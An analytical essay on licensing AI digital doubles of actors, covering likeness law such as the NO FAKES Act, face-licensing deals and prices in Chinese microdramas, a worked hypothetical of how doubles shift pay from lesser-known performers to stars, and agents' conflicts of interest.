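Suppose a studio asks a living film star to license a double for a detective film. The star refuses, and the studio then generates a detective with a different name who looks and sounds very much like the star. The studio insists that it invented the character.

Scarlett Johansson turned down OpenAI's request to use her voice for an AI assistant. In May 2024 the company demonstrated a new ChatGPT model using Sky, an existing voice that many people thought resembled hers in the film *Her*. OpenAI withdrew Sky after Johansson's lawyers got in touch, according to The A.V. Club. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress, who was speaking naturally, and no court ruled on the matter.

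If the studio used its detective in a car advertisement in California, the star would have a strong claim. The star refused and was then imitated, which is almost exactly what happened to Midler. In a film, the star could argue that the character is a realistic copy doing the star's usual job, like the figures in *Band Hero*. The studio would answer that films deserve more protection than advertisements and that many actors look alike. AB 2602 would not help because the star signed nothing, and AB 1836 would not help because it protects only the dead. The ELVIS Act might help if the studio distributed the film in Tennessee, but the studio would still raise a First Amendment defence.

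The NO FAKES Act would give the star a better claim. That claim would depend mainly on whether people could readily identify the character as the star, whatever the character's name. The committee's text excuses a "purely coincidental" resemblance only if the real person is not publicly recognised or their likeness has no commercial value, so the exception would not cover a film star. The star would still have to show that the studio knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that it was using an unauthorised replica. The rejected offer would be useful evidence of that.

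A studio that had never approached the star might have a better excuse. It could be liable only once it knew of the problem, perhaps from a lawyer's letter, and it would escape liability if it then removed the replica as soon as feasible. For a film already in cinemas, that might mean withdrawing the film or generating a new face for the detective.

OpenAI described the hardest case. Suppose the studio pays an unknown actor who resembles the star, scans that actor and generates the detective from the scans. The unknown actor has agreed, and has as much right to license their face as the star does. But if audiences see only the star, the character may also be readily identifiable as the star, who refused. The bill has no rule for choosing between the two. A judge would probably look at why the studio picked this actor, and whether it altered the face or voice to make it more like the star's.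 If the studio neither picked the actor for the resemblance nor made such changes, it is hard to see why the star should be able to stop a lookalike from working.

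## What licensing does to performers' work and pay

The case for licensing a double goes roughly like this:

1. Producers will make replicas of actors whether or not the actors agree.
2. An actor who grants a licence has some control over what the replica does.
3. A double can earn money while the actor is working elsewhere or has retired.
4. So actors gain from licensing.

Each premise is much truer of famous actors than of unknown ones. In the conclusion, "actors" could mean either the person who signs or everyone who acts for a living. Most of the evidence about deals comes from China, where microdrama producers began buying rights to use large numbers of faces in the spring of 2026.

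### Testing the premises

Some producers copy people without asking. ByteDance, which owns the Chinese microdrama platform Hongguo, has removed more than 85,000 videos with unauthorised AI copies of faces and voices since early 2026, according to The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces*. The penalties can be light. After a blogger discovered that a Hongguo series had based its villain on his photographs, the platform pulled the series and barred the producer from uploading new ones for 15 days, according to Tang (2026) in *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses*.

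But a producer who can't license a face doesn't have to steal one. The Next Web cites a director who said that most AI microdramas still use wholly synthetic faces, because buying a real one is optional and cost matters most. So if an unknown actor refuses a licence, the producer can simply invent someone. A star's refusal costs the producer more, since an invented face has no fans. The first premise is therefore strongest for people whose faces are worth stealing, and they are also the people who can best afford lawyers. (A licence doesn't make the unauthorised copies go away either, though it does give a court some idea of what a copy should have cost.)

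Control also depends on bargaining power. Joey Wang, the retired film star who licensed her younger self to a game company, got a contract that limited the use, specified an age range and set an end date. Dai Zongqi, a 33-year-old actor at China's Hengdian studios, was offered 500 yuan (about $74) for a year's use of her face in AI dramas. The offer came with a standard contract, and the director refused to discuss the terms further when she asked. Tang reports both cases.

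Another actor, Huangfu Moxi, turned down similar offers because the buyers would show her only a plot outline, and she feared they might use her face for an ugly character. She appears in *短剧演员，开始“卖脸”* (2026), a set of interviews by the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). In the same article, a middleman who buys faces for a large production company admitted that he didn't know which dramas the company had made with them, so the people who sold their faces seem to have little control over how they are used.

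The third premise is that somebody wants to hire the double. According to The Next Web, about 800 people had registered with the Shenzhen platform ActID and about 300 had agreed to license their faces, but two productions had used only around ten of those 300. One model interviewed by Sixth Tone, Wang Jinlin, put her face on ActID in May and had received no requests by October. An AI production executive told the state broadcaster that companies mainly want celebrities and microdrama influencers.

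A double that does find work may compete with the actor it depicts. Liu, a Shanghai casting agent who supplies both live-action and AI productions, told Tang that established actors should be careful in their prime because "the more you license, the fewer real roles you'll get". For any one actor, then,

gain = licence fee − (chance that the licence costs the actor a job × pay for that job)

Joey Wang stopped acting in 2004, so she had no roles to lose and nearly all of her fee was gain. But suppose an actor like Dai could earn 5,000 yuan from an ordinary job. A 500-yuan licence would leave her worse off on average if it had more than a 10 per cent chance of making her lose one such job.

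Liu advises unknown actors to "sell first, earn first" because they have few jobs to lose. That may be sound advice for one actor, but it is bad for unknown actors as a group. Liu expects prices to fall further once the market has enough faces, and each actor who sells brings that point closer. An actor who holds out gains little, because the buyer can go to someone else.

Liu and the middleman also say that an unknown actor might become famous through an AI drama. That could happen, but a producer called Pipi told 澎湃新闻 that people who license their faces may not appear in the credits. Viewers could then recognize an actor's face without knowing the actor's name. Pipi counted the lack of credit as an advantage, since a scandal about an uncredited person can't hurt the show.

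### What faces have sold for

Reported prices in China vary enormously:

| Licence | Reported fee | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| 50 unknown faces, one drama, permanent use | 10,000 yuan for all 50 | Tang |
| Unknown face, one project, non-exclusive | 500–1,500 yuan | Tang |
| Lower-tier actor or influencer, one project, non-exclusive | 3,000–5,000 yuan | Tang |
| Person with no acting career, exclusive | 1,000–5,000 yuan | 澎湃新闻 |
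| Established actor, exclusive, one year | 20,000 yuan | 澎湃新闻 |
| Joey Wang, one game, three years | a seven-figure sum | Tang |

The bulk deal pays 200 yuan (about $30) a face for permanent use. Media reports put Wang's fee at seven figures, though neither side disclosed it. If that was in yuan, she got at least 333,000 yuan a year, more than 600 times what Dai was offered. Even established actors don't earn much from licensing. A year's exclusive use of an established actor's face costs no more than half of what a few microdrama actors used to earn in a day, which Dai put at 40,000 to 50,000 yuan.

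The platform also takes a share of these fees. Sixth Tone puts the usual cut at about 30 per cent, while The Next Web says ActID takes 10 per cent. The seller of a 500-yuan licence would keep about 350 yuan at the usual rate, or 450 yuan through ActID.

No American star's fee for a double is public, but the union's advertising rates give some idea of what a less famous actor could earn from one. According to SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts*, an actor earns $10,000 for a year's streaming use of a commercial. The union separately told members that advertisers owe the full use fees for a double too. Three such commercials would bring in $30,000 without a day of filming. This is probably the best case for licensing by a working actor, though it depends on three advertisers wanting to use that actor's likeness.

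### Why a double favours the famous

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn much more than others who are almost as good. Film and recording let one performer reach millions of people at little extra cost, so audiences don't have to settle for their second choice. Each new film still took weeks of the star's time, which left many parts for other actors, but a digital double removes much of that limit on how many films a star can make.

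Suppose a star can earn $50,000 for a day's work. A furniture chain with $20,000 to spend on an actor can't hire the star, so it hires someone from the local theatre. Licensing a digital double takes almost none of the star's time, so the star now has reason to accept the $20,000 unless the advertisement would damage their reputation, and the local actor loses the job. Stars currently turn down many jobs in low-budget films, games and regional advertising because the pay isn't worth their time.

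Dubbing actors may be even more at risk of losing work. A star who licenses a voice replica to speak ten languages can replace ten voice actors. In Germany and Italy, the same actor often dubs a particular star for decades, so an actor replaced by that star's replica could lose a large part of their career.

Stars can earn only so much by licensing more uses, because advertisers pay more for a star who is scarce. If a star could sell two advertising campaigns a year at $500,000 each, five at $300,000, or twenty at $50,000, the totals would be $1 million, $1.5 million and $1 million. A good agent would stop at around five. But the star can hold to that limit only by controlling the number of uses, because a customer who has paid a flat fee for unlimited use has no reason to stop at five.

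### A hypothetical year for three performers

The following example is invented, apart from the $231 minimum daily pay for a union extra and the customary 10 per cent commission.

In a year without digital doubles, a star is paid $2 million for one film. A supporting actor works 22 days at $2,000 a day, including ten days playing the lead in a low-budget film. An extra works 120 days at $231 a day and has no agent.

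In a year with doubles, the star makes the same film and also licenses a double for the main part in three low-budget films, at $150,000 each. Without doubles, the supporting actor would have worked on one of these films. The producers generate the rest of each film around the double, including the crowds, so the extra loses 20 days' work. The supporting actor licenses a double once, for $2,000. The extra gets three payments of $231 when other productions reuse an old scan.

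| | Star | Supporting actor | Extra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Days on set without doubles | 40 | 22 | 120 |
| Days on set with doubles | 40 | 12 | 100 |
| Pay for work in person, without doubles | $2,000,000 | $44,000 | $27,720 |
| Pay for work in person, with doubles | $2,000,000 | $24,000 | $23,100 |
| Fees for own double | $450,000 | $2,000 | $693 |
| Commission without doubles | $200,000 | $4,400 | none |
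| Commission with doubles | $245,000 | $2,600 | none |
| Change in income after commission | +$405,000 | −$16,200 | −$3,927 |

The supporting actor and the extra may also lose their health insurance. To qualify through work in 2026, a member needs $28,090 in earnings or 108 eligible days of work, according to the SAG-AFTRA Health Plan's *SAG-AFTRA Health Benefits*. The supporting actor's earnings fall from $44,000 to $26,000. The extra never earned enough to qualify, but if each day on set counts as one eligible day, the extra used to qualify with 120 days and now falls short with 100.

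Many actors earn close to this threshold or less. Union figures quoted in the press during the 2023 strike suggested that only about one member in seven or eight qualified. That share somewhat overstates the poverty of working actors, because many members seldom look for screen work, but few members earn even a modest living under union contracts. The earnings requirement rises every year and will reach $31,616 by 2030.

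Performers as a group still come out ahead in this example. Suppose that two other actors also lose $20,000 parts to the star's double, and that 30 extras lose 20 days each. The change in total pay, leaving out the small fees for the other performers' own doubles, is

$450,000 − (3 × $20,000) − (30 × 20 × $231) = $251,400

The total that actors earn from digital doubles is a poor measure of how most actors are doing. An agency or studio could truthfully announce that doubles had raised performers' pay by a quarter of a million dollars even if one performer were better off and 33 were worse off.

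The example depends on the assumption that the producers would have made the three films anyway. If investors financed them only because of the star's double, nobody lost work or pay to it. The supporting actor earned $2,000 from their own double but lost a part worth $20,000, so this actor gains on average only if the chance that the film would have been made without the star's double was below 10 per cent.

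Licensing could hurt the star too. If audiences tire of the face, or a studio decides that the double is good enough, the star might not get the next $2 million film. The three licences were worth $450,000, so they were a mistake if they raised the chance of losing that film by more than 22.5 percentage points.

### Evidence on employment

Los Angeles has lost a lot of filming, but most of the loss came before AI could have caused it. FilmLA, the office that handles filming permits there, publishes quarterly counts of shoot days. The figures below are for July to September and come from WSWS (2025), a socialist news site that quotes FilmLA's report.

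| Third quarter | Shoot days |
|---|---:|
| 2021 | 10,127 |
| 2022 | 9,066 |
| 2023 | 5,311 |
| 2024 | 5,048 |
| 2025 | 4,380 |

That is a fall of 57 per cent in four years, about two-thirds of it between 2022 and 2023. Writers were on strike for nearly all of the 2023 quarter and actors for most of it, and no AI system at the time could generate a usable film scene from scratch. Filming never recovered after the strikes, probably partly because streaming companies ordered fewer series and other places offered producers better tax breaks.

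AI could have contributed to the 13 per cent fall in shoot days between 2024 and 2025, but the breakdown by type of production doesn't suggest that it did. Shoot days rose 9.7 per cent for feature films and 41.1 per cent for television comedy, both of which employ a lot of actors. This evidence is fairly weak either way, because a shoot day can involve three actors or three hundred, and video models have improved a lot since September 2025.

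The Chinese evidence looks more like displacement. Wang Yuankai, a 30-year-old who plays bosses and fathers, told The Paper (澎湃新闻) that he shot twelve microdramas in about six months after taking up the work in August 2025, but none since the lunar new year in February 2026. He turned down the few offers he received because they paid less than half his usual rate. Meanwhile, buyers in his casting groups began offering him 400 yuan to use his face in an ordinary drama, or 1,500 yuan in an expensive one. He also said that the top ten or twenty actors on Hongguo still had plenty of work each month.

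This fits the idea that AI hurts ordinary actors first, but it is one man's account. The other actors in the Chinese reports tell similar stories, though reporters looking into a slump naturally find people who are out of work. None of the accounts separates the effect of licensed doubles from that of synthetic performers. Since most AI dramas use invented faces, licensing has probably caused only a small part of the loss.

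The most quoted Chinese statistic doesn't show whether AI microdramas have reduced live-action production or only added to it. An industry association counted about 128,000 new microdramas in the first quarter of 2026, of which about 122,000 were AI microdramas. Lowy Institute's *Losing face?* describes the same share, more than 95 per cent, as dramas that used AI "somewhere in their production", which could include a drama with a human cast and AI backgrounds. Even if all 122,000 were made entirely with AI, that would leave about 6,000 others in three months. Whether live-action production shrank can't be determined without a comparable count for earlier years.

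*Microdramas boom in a shrinking Hollywood as studios chase a TikTok audience* (Interaksyon, 2026) reports that the market research firm Omdia expects microdramas to bring in $1.5 billion in the United States this year. Some of that money goes to human actors. *How SAG-AFTRA Is Dragging Hollywood Into the Vertical Microdrama Boom* (Patton, 2026) reports that a union agreement for independent low-budget productions has helped producers hire union performers. Non-union actors could still be losing jobs, as Qué! reports, if non-union producers are switching to doubles, but the Qué! summary gives no figures.

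A limited search found no before-and-after figures for American extras, dubbing actors, voice actors or actors in commercials. One forecast, PYMNTS's *An AI With No Body Just Landed a Movie Deal*, argues that the commercial case for synthetic performers lies in secondary characters, background work, dubbing and advertising, where hiring real people means dealing with schedules, contracts and agents. This is sensible reasoning about what producers would like to save, but the article doesn't measure how much of this work they have stopped paying for.

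### The promise of more work

Studios and AI companies often say that AI will be a tool for actors and not a replacement for them, as David Ellison told investors. The best version of this argument is that cheaper production could lead to more films. If a film costs a third as much to make, a studio can make three for the same money, and the total number of jobs could rise even if each film needs fewer people on set.

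Eline Van der Velden, whose company created the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood, says AI is already creating jobs in Hollywood. Her small team has grown sixfold since turning to AI and has hired actors, among others, according to CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*. There is little reason to doubt her, but sixfold growth in a small team may mean only a few dozen jobs, and a company that sells AI films would likely grow even if the industry as a whole were cutting back.

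Production costs have already fallen in China. Tang reports that a 60-episode microdrama costs 500,000 to 600,000 yuan with real actors but as little as 200,000 yuan with AI. The number of dramas has grown enormously, yet the actors in these reports still can't find work. So more output doesn't guarantee more acting jobs, at least when producers can generate the cast as well as the scenery.

Actors' pay accounts for little of what producers save by making a drama with AI. Yang, an actor who became a producer this year, said her company budgets 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for the entire cast of some live-action dramas, including extras. Hongguo guarantees around 300,000 yuan for such a drama, so the cast gets between 3 and 7 per cent of it. Even if the cast worked for free, the drama would still cost far more than an AI version, because most of the expense is the set, the crew and the shooting time.

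This means that actors can't win this work back by accepting lower pay, but also that producers could afford to keep them. A producer who generates the sets and costumes but films real actors in a plain room would give up only a small part of the saving, and would get performances that a director can shape. Studios that sincerely want AI to be a tool could work this way. Some viewers may prefer it too. Hongguo now labels AI dramas and those with human actors separately, and guarantees three times as much for the human ones, so it evidently still values live action.

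### Actors who refuse

In June 2026 Javier Bardem and Cate Blanchett launched a consent register, a free website where artists can record whether AI may use their image. Euronews' *Hollywood stars oppose AI* (2026) describes it as a tool for giving or withholding permission, although one of the page's headlines calls it an "anti-AI website". The register could be as useful to a licensing business as to an opponent of AI, because recorded consent shows honest producers which artists to approach.

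A refusal on the register can't stop anyone from copying a face, and a producer who has never promised to follow it may ignore it. The refusal could still help the performer in court. If the NO FAKES Act passes, for example, a public refusal would make it harder for the producer to claim not to have known about it.

Some people refuse to license their faces because they can't predict what a buyer will do with them. Xu Fang, a 21-year-old model in Shanghai, is suing a fashion brand that he says put his face on products he never modelled. The Next Web reports that he won't license his face to anyone because AI might change it or show him in degrading ways. A better contract might answer that objection. Huangfu Moxi said she would license her face one project at a time if the price was reasonable and the contract spelled everything out.

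Others object to licensing doubles at all. A woman in the fashion industry told 澎湃新闻 that an actor is more than a face, and that audiences come to trust actors for performing truthfully, not for looking right. On this view, licensing a double means selling the least important part of acting and teaching producers to do without the rest. The marketing chief of ActID, one of the middlemen, gave her argument some support by saying that AI dramas "don't require acting ability anyway".

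A star may also refuse a licence to protect other actors' jobs. A producer can easily replace an extra who refuses, but there is no equally good substitute for a star, so if the star refuses, the furniture chain goes back to hiring the local actor. Stars can also afford to refuse. In the worked example, the star would give up $405,000 and still have $1.8 million, while 33 other people would keep $198,600 worth of work.

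A star who licenses a double freely can do far more damage to other actors than one who is merely greedy for roles, because a star working in person can take perhaps three big parts a year, whereas a double could take thirty. This difference weakens the comparison with ordinary film parts, which defenders of licensing can rightly say nobody expects a star to turn down so that someone else can have them. Still, refusing to license does no good if another star of similar fame agrees to it.

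According to Huangfu, the people who license their faces in China are mostly influencers and third- or fourth-tier actors, while leading actors refuse because their faces are valuable brands and their fans would object. Joey Wang and Qi Wei are exceptions. Qi, a popular actor, licensed her image for an AI-animated drama in August. If Huangfu is right, most of the actors who could make real money from a double don't want one, and many others who would license theirs can't find a buyer.

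### Whose interests the agency serves

The ordinary 10 per cent commission gives an agency a good reason to seek high fees for its client. This works well for a double when the agency gets a paid licence from someone who was going to use the client's face anyway, or when the client couldn't have done the job in person because of age, illness, retirement or a clash of dates. In these cases the client gives up little by licensing the double.

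An agent's and a client's interests differ when a double replaces work the client could have done. Suppose a studio offers $100,000 for the actor in person or $80,000 for the double. If the client takes the lower offer, the agency, on a 10% commission, loses $2,000 and the client loses $18,000. The agent may think it worth losing $2,000 to avoid weeks of arguing over dates, travel and billing. The client might also prefer the double, since it could mean a month off. But the agent should tell the client plainly which offer is better for each of them.

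The agency also bears little of the long-term risk. If a double appears in too many bad films, the actor's career suffers permanently, while the agency can still earn money from other clients. The actor may also leave for another agency in two years, which gives the current agency some reason to prefer licence fees now to a better reputation for the actor later.

Conflicts between clients are harder to spot. If one agency represented both the star and the supporting actor in the worked example, its commission from the two would rise by $43,200, from $204,400 to $247,600, even though the supporting actor had lost $16,200. This could happen without the agency doing anything improper, and the supporting actor might never learn that the part went to a fellow client's double. Agencies have always put forward several clients for the same role, but until now stars have not had time to compete for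 most roles.

Agencies that also work for the customer have the most obvious conflict of interest. An agency that finds advertisers for a star's double, and is also paid to find celebrities for one of those advertisers, can't get the best price for both. Takahashi (2026), in *Why talent agents, the game industry, esports, brands and creators should be*, discusses ten legal cases on how agents should avoid conflicts when they represent both artists and brands. The cases concern California's Talent Agencies Act, which licenses agents and applies to creators and artists in the game industry as well as to actors.

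The Act already has rules that might apply to doubles. It prohibits an agency from splitting fees with an employer, and from referring artists to a company in which it has a financial interest for certain services, including photography and audition tapes. An agency that sends clients to be scanned by a company it partly owns would have to argue that scanning differs from photography. Nobody seems to have tested this in court, and an agency that does the scanning itself might fall outside the wording.

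Hollywood had a similar fight over "packaging fees". For decades, agencies that put together the writer, director and stars of a television series took these fees from the studio instead of commission from their clients. Writers argued that an agency paid by the studio had little reason to push for higher pay for writers. In 2019 thousands of them fired their agents over the practice. The big agencies eventually agreed to give up packaging fees and to limit their ownership of production companies to 20 per cent.

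An AI studio could pay a talent agency a packaging fee for access to doubles of all its clients, and the agency could then encourage each client to accept a modest fee to keep the catalogue full. There is no evidence that any agency has done this, but agents and AI studios are getting closer. In October 2026 Dante DeSario, a former agent at United Talent Agency, launched Collage, a management firm for AI studios. *Collage Wants to Navigate New AI Studios Through the Hollywood System* (Cheng, 2026) reports that he hoped to be "the bridge" between these studios and traditional Hollywood. Collage represents the studios, but an agency that represented both the studios and the actors whose doubles they hire would have a conflict of interest.

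An actor can address some of an agent's conflicts of interest in the agency contract. The contract could require the agency to disclose any payment from the customer and any stake in the companies that scan, store or use the double. It could also bar the agency from taking a commission when a double fills a part that the actor was available and willing to play in person. The agent would then recommend the double only when the actor had no better job available.
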